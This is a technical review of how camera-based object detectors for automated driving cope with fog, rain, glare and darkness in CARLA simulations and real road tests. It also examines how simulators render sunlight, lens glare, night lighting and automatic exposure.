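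The order of the conditions depends as much on the editing software as on the detectors, because 20% snow and 20% fog aren't equally severe. With snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first step, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the software. Dimming a photograph removes little detail until it is almost black, so the high figures for darkening don't show that these detectors work at night.

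Comparing detectors within one row is safer but still somewhat uncertain, because Pettersen and Zhu scored only the best-recognised object in each image. If fog made a detector more confident about a second car than about the first, the test could record a failure even though the detector still found both.

Differences in training, rather than architecture, could account for much of Faster R-CNN's large lead, because Pettersen and Zhu downloaded their detectors already trained. In the Frankfurt study, where all the detectors learned from the same images, Faster R-CNN scored only 0.009 higher than FCOS. The average fog level at which Faster R-CNN failed, 70%, is a poor safety limit, although Pettersen and Zhu suggest using it as one. The standard deviation was 18 points, so many of the photographs must have caused a failure in thinner fog.

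## Five detectors and a stop sign in 972 simulated conditions

A detector can find an object too late for the car to stop. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested for this in CARLA. A virtual car drove along a straight road towards a stop sign while five detectors scored the images from its front camera. The car stayed at 30 mph whatever they found, and the researchers then checked whether the detectors had recognised the sign while there was still room to stop.

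The five detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, one with a 50-layer network for extracting image features and one with 101 layers. All five were pretrained on the COCO photographs.

In the first set of runs, cloudiness, precipitation and fog density each took the values 0, 33.33 and 66.67. With three sun altitudes and three azimuths, this gave 243 weather settings, and the researchers ran each of them with four versions of the scene. The sign was fully visible in one version, and a parked ambulance hid a small or moderate part of it in two others. In the fourth, a fire engine behind the sign camouflaged it. The researchers class this as high occlusion, although a vehicle behind the sign can't cover it.

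A second set of 1,056 scenarios extended the settings to CARLA's full ranges and added other obstructions, including trees, bushes, a pole and a pedestrian. In some scenarios, the sign had graffiti, a printed patch designed to mislead detectors, or a changed colour and texture.

### How early the detectors must find the sign

The researchers calculated the stopping distance in metres as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

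where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient, which is higher the better the tyres grip the road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and dividing by 3.6 converts km/h to metres per second.

The second term is the braking distance. Full braking slows a car at f × g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A car travelling at v metres per second therefore stops in v² / (2 × f × g) metres. With the speed in km/h, the constant in the denominator becomes 2 × 9.81 × 3.6² = 254, which the formula rounds to 250.

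At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) and with a reaction time of one second, the formula gives these distances:

| Road | Friction coefficient | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.75 | 13.4 m | 12.4 m | 25.8 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.25 | 13.4 m | 37.3 m | 50.7 m |

A run passed if the mean confidence of the five detectors reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and stayed at or above 0.75 from then on. Any confidence below 0.20 counted as zero. Vassilev and colleagues don't explain why they used 25.55 metres when their formula gives 25.84. Most of the distances in their results are three metres apart, such as 22.55, 25.55 and 28.55 metres, so they may have chosen the measuring point closest to the calculated distance.

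They also applied this dry-road limit to the rainy runs, which make up 648 of the 972 scenarios in the first set. A run in heavy rain passes if the mean confidence reaches 0.75 at 30 metres, but a car on the wet road in the table would stop about 21 metres beyond the sign. The published case studies can't show which rainy runs would pass a 50.7-metre limit, because the farthest distance they give is 43.55 metres. That limit may also be too strict for ordinary rain, since the researchers give a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for the friction of wet or icy asphalt, and at 0.6 the stopping distance is only 29 metres.

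Even on a dry road, 25.55 metres is a short stopping distance. The researchers say they calculated it for a comfortable stop, but a friction coefficient of 0.75 means braking at 7.4 m/s², which is emergency braking. At a gentler 4 m/s², the car would need about 36 metres, including the reaction distance.

The confidence limit is strict by comparison. If one of the five detectors misses the sign, the other four need an average confidence of 0.94 to bring the mean up to 0.75. If two miss it, the mean can't exceed 0.60 and the run fails. A car with a single detector, however, might do better or worse than the mean.

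Confidence scores from different detectors also aren't on a common scale, as the widely differing best thresholds in Smajić's pedestrian tests showed. All five detectors could be correct and still average 0.70 if some of them rarely give high scores. Vassilev and colleagues note that 0.75 suits their scenario and isn't a general safety limit.

### Fog and darkness had the largest effect

Dense fog and low sun altitude affected detection more than the other weather settings did. The best evidence for the effect of fog is a set of curves showing YOLOv8's mean confidence as the car approached the sign. In all four versions of the scene, including the one with nothing in front of the sign, confidence fell as fog density rose from 0 to 66.67.

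Each curve averages 81 scenarios. The researchers ran every combination of settings, so each fog level has the same mix of clouds, rain and sun positions. Any difference between the curves must therefore come from the fog, alone or together with another setting. Sorting finished images by fog, as Smajić did, doesn't rule out other causes.

The fog levels are too far apart to show where the decline begins. Openpilot's estimates started to worsen at a density of about 40, which lies between two of the levels, 33.33 and 66.67.

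Vassilev and colleagues published these curves only for YOLOv8 but report similar trends for the other four detectors. They also made ten heat maps per detector, one for each pair of weather settings, but published only YOLOv8's map for fog density and sun altitude. The published results therefore don't show whether the DETR models handled fog better than the YOLO models, or how close rain's effect was to that of fog.

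The heat map shows the standard deviation of YOLOv8's confidence rather than the confidence itself. It was highest with the densest fog and the lowest sun. Because the map covers only one detector, the standard deviation must measure how much confidence varied between runs or distances, not between detectors. A high value could mean that YOLOv8 found the sign in some of those runs and missed it in others. If it had missed the sign every time, the standard deviation would have been zero, just as it would be if YOLOv8 had found the sign with the same high confidence every time.

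In the first set, "low sun altitude" means night rather than a sun low in the sky, because the grid goes straight from 10° below the horizon to 23.33° above it. The result may therefore partly depend on whether the car's headlights were on.

The first set also contained no direct glare. The researchers say that on this road an azimuth of 180° puts the sun directly in front of the car, so the grid's azimuths of 0°, 120° and 240° put it either behind the car or 60° to one side of straight ahead. A camera would need a field of view wider than 120° to capture the sun in either of the side positions.

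Vassilev and colleagues say that a significant portion of all runs passed, but they give no count. Pass rates for each detector at each fog level would show how large the effect was and whether all five detectors shared it.

### The case studies combine weather with a hidden or altered sign

The researchers describe eight runs in detail as examples of poor performance. The table's weather column lists cloudiness, precipitation and fog density, in that order. The last column gives the distance at which the mean confidence rose above 0.75 and stayed there.

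| Run | Weather | Sun altitude | Sign | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Above 0.75 from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 23.33° | Behind an ambulance | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| 325 | 0 / 66.67 / 0 | −10° | Behind an ambulance | Close to 0 | 12.55 m |
| 330 | 33.33 / 66.67 / 0 | 23.33° | Behind an ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | 66.67 / 33.33 / 33.33 | −10° | Behind an ambulance | Close to 0 | 11–12 m |
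| 156 | 100 / 100 / 57.14 | 10° | Behind a tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| 438 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 75° | Altered | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 690 | 0 / 0 / 0 | −10° | Altered | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 842 | 0 / 0 / 71.43 | 10° | Altered | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

All eight runs failed, but none had an intact, fully visible sign. The ambulance alone caused a failure. In run 117, on a clear day, the detectors reached the required confidence 12 metres too late. Rain, darkness and fog delayed them by only another 1 to 2.5 metres, which is less than the usual spacing between measuring points.

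The ambulance may have hidden the effect of the weather. If it blocks enough of the sign to prevent detection until the car is about 14 metres away, the detectors cannot find the sign at longer distances, where fog matters most because there is more of it between the camera and the sign.

Run 156 had the worst weather of the eight, with full cloud, the heaviest rain, thick fog and a low sun. It also had the highest confidence at 25.55 metres, 0.70, which was 0.05 below the limit. A car that accepted a confidence of 0.65 would have detected the sign at that distance. The mean confidence then rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres, fell again and didn't settle until about 8 metres. The researchers describe this as catastrophic, but they don't show the same tree in clear weather, so the tree could have caused most of the instability.

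The first set is a full grid, so for each of runs 325, 330 and 689 it already contains a run with the same weather and no ambulance blocking the sign. Publishing those runs for comparison would separate the effect of the weather from that of the ambulance without any new simulation.

### The glare run resembles a clear day

Vassilev and colleagues present run 690 as a case of severe glare, with the sun directly ahead. But the sun's altitude in that run was −10°, below the horizon, so it couldn't shine into the lens. They call the same altitude night in run 325. Either they recorded the altitude wrongly, or the brightness they describe comes from the way CARLA draws the sky after sunset.

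The light had little visible effect on the detectors in either case. In run 438, which used a sign with the same kind of alteration under a high sun, detection confidence changed in much the same way.

| Distance to the sign | Run 438, sun at 75° | Run 690, sun at −10° |
|---|---|---|
| 40.55 m | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 37.55 m | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 25.55 m | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 19.55 m | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16.55 m | 0.42 | 0.40 |

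The detectors' confidence in run 690 was about the same as in the other run at four of these distances and higher at 19.55 metres. It should have been clearly lower if glare had blinded them. Both runs also had a deep dip in confidence at around 30 metres, to 0.15 in one and 0.20 in the other. The altered sign was common to both runs, so it is the likely cause of the whole pattern, including the dips.

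Run 842 gives better evidence that weather matters. With a similarly altered sign in thick fog, mean confidence was about 0.02 at both 43.55 and 25.55 metres, compared with about 0.65 and 0.40 in clear air. The sun was also lower than in run 438, at 10° instead of 75°, but fog is the more likely cause because run 690 had even less daylight and still matched run 438 at the stopping distance.

Close to the sign, the foggy run did no worse than the clear one. It reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, while run 438 didn't stay above that level until about 8 metres. This fits the idea that fog mainly hides signs at a distance.

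### Disagreement between detectors can miss a shared failure

Vassilev and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation of the five confidence scores at each distance and used it as a stand-in for uncertainty. If some detectors find the sign and others don't, at least one is wrong, and a car could treat the disagreement as a warning without knowing which one is wrong.

The measure fails when all the detectors are wrong together. Suppose each detector gives the sign either a confidence of 0.90 or nothing at all:

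| Detectors that find the sign | Mean confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

As fog thickens and the detectors fail to detect the sign one after another, the standard deviation rises, levels off and then falls back to zero. A car that relied only on disagreement between detectors to trigger a warning would get one in moderately thick fog but not in the thickest.

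Counting every confidence below 0.20 as zero makes this worse. If five detectors give slightly different scores between 0.05 and 0.19, the scores are faint evidence of a sign, but the cutoff turns them all into zeros, which looks like perfect agreement that there is no sign.

Run 438 contains a shared failure of this kind. At 31.55 metres, the mean confidence dropped to 0.15 and the standard deviation also shrank, because the detectors had lost the stop sign together. The researchers treat a low standard deviation combined with a low mean as an indication of systemic failure.

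That check works in a simulator, where the tester knows a stop sign is ahead. On a real road, all five detectors also score zero when there is no sign. A car would need other information, such as a map that marks the sign, to tell a missed sign from an absent one.

### Five detectors with the same training photographs

The five NIST detectors all trained on COCO, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had trained on different data. If COCO contains few stop signs in fog or at night, all five have the same gap in their training, which may explain their failures in those conditions. Such a gap can matter a great deal. In tests by Panwar and colleagues, training a YOLOv8 model in dense CARLA fog more than doubled its score in that fog.

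The five detectors also overlap in design. YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 belong to the same family, the two DETR models differ mainly in the size of their feature network, and RT-DETR is a faster detector derived from DETR.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often two neural networks fail on the same image. The small networks classified handwritten letters or low-resolution pictures of animals and machines. They expressed the overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if the two networks' failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

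The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74 when the networks were trained on the same images, and fell to between 0.57 and 0.66 when each was trained on a different half of them. Changing one network's architecture or starting weights made almost no difference.

If each network fails on a share p of the images and the correlation is ρ, both fail on a share of

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each network fails on 10% of the images and the failures are unrelated, both fail on 1%. With a correlation of 0.7, both fail on 7.3%, so when one network fails, the other also fails in nearly three cases out of four. Training them on separate data only lowers the correlation to about 0.6 and the joint failure rate to 6.4%.

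Some of this overlap would occur however the networks were trained, because no network can read an illegible letter and no detector could find a sign that fog has erased from the image. The effect of separate training data is also hard to isolate, because the networks trained on different halves were slightly less accurate. But *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports a similar pattern, with errors becoming less correlated as the training methods diverged and least correlated when the training datasets differed. The problem is not limited to neural networks. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes correlated failures in deliberately diverse systems as a robust result, replicated in experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others.

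In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) provide a closer comparison with the NIST detectors. They ran seven detectors on images from a drive through a CARLA town. In each image, they counted the misses and false boxes that two detectors shared, and divided that count by the number of real objects and false boxes. YOLOv8n, the smallest version of YOLOv8, had an error rate of 19.4% on its own. The table gives the errors it shared with other detectors.

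| Second detector | Errors shared with YOLOv8n |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 15.6% |
| SSD | 15.3% |
| YOLOv11n | 14.5% |
| RetinaNet | 10.0% |
| RT-DETR | 9.6% |
| FCOS | 7.8% |

If two detectors made errors independently at YOLOv8n's rate, they would share about 4%, and every pair in the table shares much more. Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors from the YOLO family tend to fail together, and that mixing different designs covers more errors. SSD doesn't quite fit this pattern, because it isn't a YOLO model but shares nearly as many errors as YOLOv5n. It had the lowest accuracy of the five detectors in their main comparison, and a detector that makes many errors will share more of them with any other detector.

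Architecture seems to matter more here than in the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, probably because they only added one layer to a small network, while a YOLO model and FCOS differ throughout. The NIST group of two YOLO models and three DETR-type models is probably more varied than a set of YOLO versions, but much less varied than five unrelated systems.

Adding detectors doesn't remove the errors they all share. In Nagao and Machida's tests, a group of four detectors had 5.0% of its errors in common, by the same measure, and adding a fifth reduced this only to 4.4%. Voting can't correct those errors because none of the detectors has the right answer. These figures cover a whole drive, so they don't give the overlap in fog or darkness, which could be larger.

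The shared training data does help the NIST comparison, because if one detector coped with fog and the others failed, different training photographs couldn't be the reason. But when all five fail in fog, the result doesn't show whether the image lacked detail or the training data lacked foggy scenes. A sixth detector trained on foggy driving scenes would help settle this, as fog-trained detectors did in other experiments.

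### Two approaches on a real road

Vassilev and colleagues compared their simulation with two runs in a real car driven by a human, at 10 and 25 mph. The same five detectors scored the camera images. In both runs, a person stood in front of the stop sign, partly hiding it, so the runs tested occlusion and provide no evidence about fog, rain or darkness.

At 10 mph, the mean confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres from the sign and stayed high until about 12 metres. At about 10 metres, it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, then rose above 0.75 again at about 7 metres. The stopping distance at that speed is about 6 metres, so confidence recovered just before the car had to brake. The researchers still count the dip as unsafe because it could make a car release its brakes.

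Whether a short dip has this effect depends on the rest of the software. Most driving systems include a tracker, which keeps an object on record for a while after the detector stops detecting it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested five attacks that alter a stop sign to mislead detectors. The attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on average against the detector alone, but none made the complete driving system run the stop sign at common speeds in cases where it stopped correctly without the attack.

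The reason was the distance at which the attacks worked. In one example at 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking it. The dips in runs 438 and 690 might therefore matter less than the researchers suggest, depending on how many frames they lasted. A tracker can't help in runs such as 117, where the detectors hadn't found the sign by the stopping distance.

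The real run at 25 mph is the study's clearest example of this second kind of failure, a shared one that a measure of disagreement would not reveal. All five detectors missed the sign from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of about 19 metres, so both mean confidence and disagreement were zero. Mean confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. With a one-second reaction time on a dry road, a car that first responded there would have stopped nearly 7 metres beyond the sign.

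A person partly hid the sign in both runs, but the detectors found it at 28 metres in one and 13 metres in the other. This difference is hard to interpret. The person could have been in a slightly different position, or the higher speed could have caused motion blur, which CARLA's camera doesn't reproduce. Neither run had a matching approach with nobody in front of the sign.

The researchers call the agreement with the simulation qualitative, meaning that similar dips and late detections occurred in both. *SoK* (2022) describes a more exact method for a similar problem. It recorded 20 real approaches to a stop sign at 10 mph, starting 300 feet (91 metres) away, and one simulated approach on a similar road, then correlated the simulated confidence scores with those from each real approach. Repeating the NIST road test in this way, with an unobstructed sign by day, at night and in fog, would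 test the weather results directly.

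## How simulators draw sunlight, glare and night

When a tester sets CARLA's sun to an altitude of 10°, the renderer computes the image using simplified rules for light and lenses, because it has to draw many images per second. It reproduces some effects of a low sun well, such as the direction and length of shadows, but it only imitates the look of glare.

### From the sun setting to the pixel

Unreal Engine, which draws CARLA's images, treats the sun as a directional light whose parallel rays come from the altitude and azimuth the tester chose. The sky acts as a second, weaker light that also reaches shaded surfaces. A level road receives sunlight in proportion to the sine of the sun's altitude, and a vertical surface facing the sun in proportion to the cosine. With the sun at 10°, the road gets 17% of the light it would get from the same sun overhead, while the back of a car pointed away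 from the sun gets 98% of its maximum. A camera pointed the same way therefore records a bright car on a dim road.

The renderer then works out which points the sun can't reach. This puts shadows in the right places, but their edges may be too sharp. The sun appears about half a degree wide, so the edge of a shadow blurs with distance from the object. With the sun at 10°, light passing the top of a 5-metre pillar travels 29 metres before it reaches the ground, and the shadow's edge there is about 27 centimetres wide. If the pillar is only 30 centimetres thick, the end of its shadow almost fades away. A renderer that ignores the sun's width draws a sharp, dark stripe instead, which might confuse a detector more than the real shadow would.

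Sunlight also bounces off the road and nearby walls. CARLA's *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp* (2026), the source file for the cameras in the Unreal Engine 5 version, turns on Lumen, which estimates this indirect light. The cameras can also use ray tracing, which follows light paths through the scene, but the simulator's graphics quality level can switch it on or off for every camera. The same test script can produce different images on two computers with different quality settings.

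The resulting brightness values span a much wider range than an ordinary image can store. Exposure scales them, as shutter and gain do in a real camera. Bloom spreads light from the brightest areas over their surroundings, and lens flare adds ghost images of bright objects. Tone mapping then compresses the values, usually to 256 levels per colour. The tone curve flattens at both ends, so a dark coat and a slightly lighter road can get nearly the same pixel value.

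CARLA's *Cameras and sensors*, which covers the older Unreal Engine 4 version, describes one switch for all the camera effects: bloom, lens flare, automatic exposure, grain, blur outside the focal distance and darkening towards the image border. A tester who turns it off to remove glare also turns off automatic exposure. The newer code has separate intensity values for bloom and lens flare, so a tester can set both to zero and repeat a failed low-sun run to see whether they caused the failure. If the detector still fails, shade, shadows or exposure are more likely causes.

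In CARLA, the map can also affect the camera image. Early versions stored image effects in the map instead of the camera. The current code still copies the map's settings to each camera, then restores many of the camera's own values, including exposure, bloom and lens flare. It doesn't restore the strength of the tone curve or the darkening at the image border, so these can differ between two towns even if the weather and camera settings are identical.

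According to a comment in the code, Windows and Linux seem to produce different images with the same exposure compensation. The line that should correct this on Linux adds 0.0, so it has no effect.

### Glare in a real lens

In an ideal camera, a point of light would reach a single pixel. In a real one, some of the light scatters and reflects inside the lens and the housing and lands on other pixels. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this with a glare spread function:

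g(r) = p₁ δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄),

where r is the distance in pixels from the point where the light should land. The first term is the light that lands there, and the second is the halo around it. The four parameters depend on the camera and its lens. The recorded image is the true scene with every point spread out in this way, so a bright source in one corner adds some light to the opposite corner.

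The sun's own image is tiny. In a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 100° field of view, the focal length is about 806 pixels and the sun is about 7 pixels across, covering 44 pixels out of two million. It matters because it is so much brighter than everything else. The ratio between the brightness of the sun and that of a sunlit road is

π / (ρ × Ω × sin(altitude)),

where ρ is the share of light the road reflects and Ω = 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ steradians is the patch of sky the sun covers. For asphalt that reflects 10% of the light, with the sun at 10°, the ratio is about 2.7 million. Light from the sky also brightens the road, so a million is a reasonable round figure.

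If 1% of the sun's light scattered evenly over the image, every pixel would gain about 21% of the road's brightness. A dark car that is one fifth as bright as the road would then appear about one third as bright as the road. The effect is stronger near the sun because the halo is densest there.

Extra light also adds noise. A sensor counts light as electrons, and the random variation in that count is roughly the square root of the count. The next table shows invented numbers for one pixel on a dark car and one on the road beside it.

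| Case | Car | Road | Difference | Noise in the road pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glare | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 32 |
| Glare adds 10,000 electrons | 10,200 | 11,000 | 800 | 105 |
| Same glare, but a pixel holds at most 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | – |

In the second case the car is still in the image, but the difference is only about eight times the noise instead of 25. In the third, the pixels are saturated and the car has disappeared from the image. Alam and colleagues point out that even cameras with a high dynamic range may saturate in the brightest parts of a scene. They add that carmakers often save money and space by using simple lenses without anti-glare coatings, which produce much stronger glare than the lenses in high-end cameras.

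CARLA's bloom resembles the halo, but its shape and strength come from settings rather than measurements of a particular lens. Film grain also has its own intensity setting, which the camera code doesn't raise when the sun adds light. In monoDrive, another driving simulator, the brightness of the visible sun is set separately from the light it casts on the scene. Simulated glare may therefore be milder or harsher than the glare in the car's own camera, including in the runs where openpilot stopped most safely.

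A tester could make the simulated halo more like that of a given camera. Alam and colleagues measured the halo by photographing a small lamp behind a 2-millimetre opening at several exposures and combining the pictures. CARLA's newer camera code accepts an image as the pattern for its bloom, so a measured halo could replace the default one. The rendered sun would still need a realistic brightness.

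### When the sun shines into the camera

Li, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *A novel method for predicting and mapping the presence of sun glare*, give a simple rule for when the sun dazzles a driver. Both of these angles have to be below 25°:

- horizontal angle = |sun azimuth − driving direction|
- vertical angle = |sun altitude − slope of the road|

Nothing may block the sun, either.

Suppose a driver is heading due west (270°) on a level street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at 6 pm on 20 September. The glare directions that Li and colleagues list for this hour imply a solar azimuth of 264.3°, so the horizontal angle between the sun and the driver's heading is 5.7°. The standard solar position formula gives an altitude of about 8°. Both angles are well below 25°, so the driver faces glare unless a building or tree blocks the sun. On a street heading 300°, the horizontal angle would be 35.7°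 and there would be no glare. At 4 pm the sun is still about 29° high, so it doesn't dazzle the westbound driver.

Glare can also occur at noon in winter. On 20 December in Cambridge, the noon sun is about 24° high, and Li and colleagues list glare at that hour for anyone driving roughly south. A sweep that places the noon sun high in the sky omits this case.

One method checked whether anything blocked the sun by calculating where it would appear in Google Street View panoramas and using a neural network to determine whether that spot was sky. At one site, the method predicted that the sun would disappear behind an obstacle at 6:45 pm, and a photograph showed it hidden at 6:46. At seven other sites, the error was less than three minutes. Trees and buildings greatly reduced glare in the city.

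The same check works in CARLA, because its segmentation camera labels the sky. In the westbound example, a level camera with a focal length of 806 pixels would show the sun about 80 pixels to the left of the image centre and 110 pixels above it. If the segmentation image shows a leaf or a wall at that spot, the sun is blocked and the run doesn't test glare.

The 25° limit comes from studies of human drivers, so a camera may need a different one. A camera with a 100° field of view can capture the sun up to 50° to either side, and sunlight can also reach the lens from outside the frame. Still, by the 25° limit, an even sweep rarely tests direct glare. On a level road, the window covers 25° of the 90° of altitude above the horizon and 50° of the 360° of azimuth, which is 3.9% of the combinations. If the 333 sun positions in Beck and colleagues' sweep were evenly spread, about 13 would fall inside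 it.

### Adver-City's glare scenes

*Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024) is a set of images and other sensor data from CARLA for testing detectors in bad weather. Karvat and Givigi chose five stretches of road, partly using US crash statistics: an intersection and a straight road in a town, and an intersection, a straight road and a curved road in the countryside. They simulated each with sparse and dense traffic in 11 combinations of weather and daylight, for a total of 110 scenarios of about 22 seconds each. Glare occurs only in daytime scenarios. In one published example, it badly affects the main car's front camera, while two roadside cameras have a clear view of the same scene.

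The researchers measured the effect on a camera alone by running YOLOv8, trained on the COCO photographs, on images from the main car's front camera. The table gives YOLOv8's detection scores.

| Condition | Day, sparse | Day, dense | Night, sparse | Night, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rain | 46.7 | 44.4 | 33.9 | 35.1 |
| Heavy rain | 42.1 | 41.8 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| Fog | 48.6 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 34.2 |
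| Fog and heavy rain | 38.7 | 40.9 | 34.4 | 26.7 |
| Glare | 38.7 | 38.9 | – | – |

Among the daytime conditions, the detector scored lowest under glare in dense traffic, and glare tied with foggy heavy rain for the lowest score in sparse traffic. The average score was 38.8 under glare and 43.1 across the other four daytime conditions. The table has no row for clear weather, so it doesn't show how much glare lowered the detector's score.

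That difference of about four points is hard to interpret because Karvat and Givigi simulated every scenario separately, so the cars and pedestrians behaved slightly differently each time. Each score also covers only five stretches of road. More traffic lowered the daytime fog score by 7.2 points but raised the score for heavy rain at night by 6.2, so traffic can change a score by more than the gap between glare and the other daytime conditions.

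The effect of glare could also be larger than the measured average, because some frames in a glare scenario may contain no glare. The curved road climbs, then descends, between trees, so the car's direction, its slope and the view of the sun all change during the run. Applying the 25° rule and the sky check to each frame, then scoring the frames with direct sun separately, would measure the effect more clearly.

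Night had a larger effect. Across the four conditions with both day and night runs, the average score fell 26%, from 43.1 to 32.0. The score fell in all eight comparisons, so chance differences in traffic are unlikely to explain the drop.

### Night below the horizon

Real daylight fades gradually after sunset. On a clear evening, the light on the ground drops from a few hundred lux at sunset to about 3 lux when the sun is 6° below the horizon, and some daylight remains until the sun is about 18° below. Twilight is difficult for a camera because the sky is still bright while the road is already dark.

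CARLA may skip most of twilight. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) report in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* that the light in CARLA stays dark whenever the sun is below 0°. They first rendered images in the Unreal Engine 4 version with the sun at −90°, −30°, 30° and 90°, so half of the settings were night. They later replaced −30° and 30° with 10° and 45° to get more varied light.

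They tested no sun altitudes between −30° and 0°, so their remark doesn't establish what CARLA draws at −5°. Vassilev and colleagues' glare run at −10° doesn't either, because its recorded altitude may be wrong. Rendering one image per degree from 5° to −20°, with the exposure fixed, would show whether a particular version draws twilight. If it doesn't, half the runs in a sweep with sun altitudes spaced evenly from −90° to 90° will produce nearly the same picture.

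After dark, what a detector can find depends on the lamps in the scene. Standard CARLA 0.9.6 had no lit car lamps, according to THI, a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany. THI added lit car lamps and lamp posts for its own dataset of 19,500 images. Later versions of CARLA have both.

A game engine usually draws a headlight as a cone of light that brightens the road and a glowing surface that shows where the lamp is. A real low beam has a sharp upper edge that keeps most of the light out of other drivers' eyes. A pedestrian 40 metres ahead may therefore have bright shoes and trousers and an almost black upper body. If the simulated cone has no such edge, it lights the whole person, which makes them easier to detect than on a real road.

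Oncoming headlights can saturate the pixels around them in a real camera's image, and the halo can hide a person standing beside the car. In a simulator, the lamp's glowing surface and its cone of light are separate, so a lamp can light the road strongly without looking bright enough to produce this halo. A detector that misses no one beside oncoming cars in a simulator may therefore still miss people in a real camera's images.

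Noise is the other large omission. If a pixel collects 8,000 electrons by day and 20 at night, the random variation is about 1% of the signal by day and 22% at night. A real camera amplifies the noise along with the weak night signal, so the night image is bright enough but grainy. CARLA can also brighten the image, but its code doesn't tie the amount of grain to the amplification.

The current code does model one consequence of darkness. A real camera keeps its shutter open longer at night, which blurs anything that moves. CARLA now calculates the exposure time as

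t = N² / 2^EV,

where N is the lens's f-number (2 by default) and EV is the exposure value, a logarithmic measure of scene brightness. It then limits t to between 0.05 and 20 milliseconds. A sunlit scene with an EV of 15 gives 0.12 milliseconds. A street with an EV of 3 would need half a second, so the limit of 20 milliseconds applies and the simulator brightens the image instead. An object that crosses the image at 500 pixels per second smears over 10 pixels at night and less than a tenth of a pixel by day.

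Before this change, CARLA turned off motion blur in images smaller than 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Night results from older versions may therefore overstate how well detectors find moving targets, especially small ones.

### How automatic exposure changes the result

Automatic exposure adjusts the image until its overall brightness is close to a target. If dusk cuts the light to a tenth, the simulator multiplies the remaining light by ten, and the picture looks much as it did before. In a real camera, the same correction would also amplify the noise. So a detector may pass at dusk in the simulator but fail on the road, where noise makes people's outlines grainy.

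Automatic exposure can also create a failure. Suppose a camera sets its exposure from the plain average of the image, the road has a brightness of 200 and a dark car has 40. When a strip of sky with a brightness of 10,000 fills a tenth of the picture, the average rises from about 200 to 1,180 and the camera darkens everything. With an ordinary gamma curve and a middle-grey target, the pixel values change like this:

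| Picture | Road | Dark car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bright sky | 117 | 56 | 61 |
| Bright sky in a tenth of the picture | 52 | 25 | 27 |

The car and the light on it are unchanged. A camera that ignored the brightest tenth of the picture would keep the values in the first row. Real cameras also darken the scene when the sky is bright, but they measure brightness in different ways. Another simulator, documented in IAMAI Simulations' *Supported imaging/capture camera customizations*, offers manual exposure and two automatic methods, one of which sorts the pixels into a histogram of 64 brightness levels. The choice of exposure method can affect whether a detector misses an object under a low sun.

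Images can also be wrongly exposed because the camera hasn't had time to adapt to the light. A new camera in CARLA has no earlier images from which to set its exposure, so without a correction it starts from a default and takes seconds to adapt. At 20 images per second, three seconds of adaptation would spoil 60 images at the start of every run. The current code makes the exposure jump to its target during the first two images, so only the first is wrongly exposed. It doesn't do this when a script changes the weather while a camera is already running. A sweep that switches from noon to night and scores the next image may therefore record a miss because the camera is still set for noon.

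Testers can avoid this problem by letting the simulation run for a few seconds after each change and discarding the images from that period. Lumen's indirect light also takes a moment to update when the sun's position changes. To find out whether exposure caused a particular failure, a tester can repeat the run at a fixed exposure. CARLA can also log the exposure of every image, so the tester can check whether the misses coincide with sudden changes in exposure.

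### More realistic light, less control

CARLA now runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, which improves indirect light and, through new motion blur, the rendering of night scenes. It still uses image effects instead of a model of a lens. CARLA's *Camera post-process presets* explains how to adjust bloom, lens flare, exposure and film grain by hand while watching the result, then save the values as a preset. This makes a camera's look repeatable, but settings chosen by eye may not reproduce the contrast or noise of a real sensor.

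The move also makes older results harder to compare with new ones. The same detector may fail at a sun altitude of 10° in the old version and pass at that altitude in the new one, because nearly every step that turns the setting into pixels has changed. The new camera code can also render an image at as little as a quarter of its final width and height, then enlarge it with DLSS, Nvidia's neural upscaler. A neural network then fills in some of the detail in a distant pedestrian, so detector tests should leave this option off.

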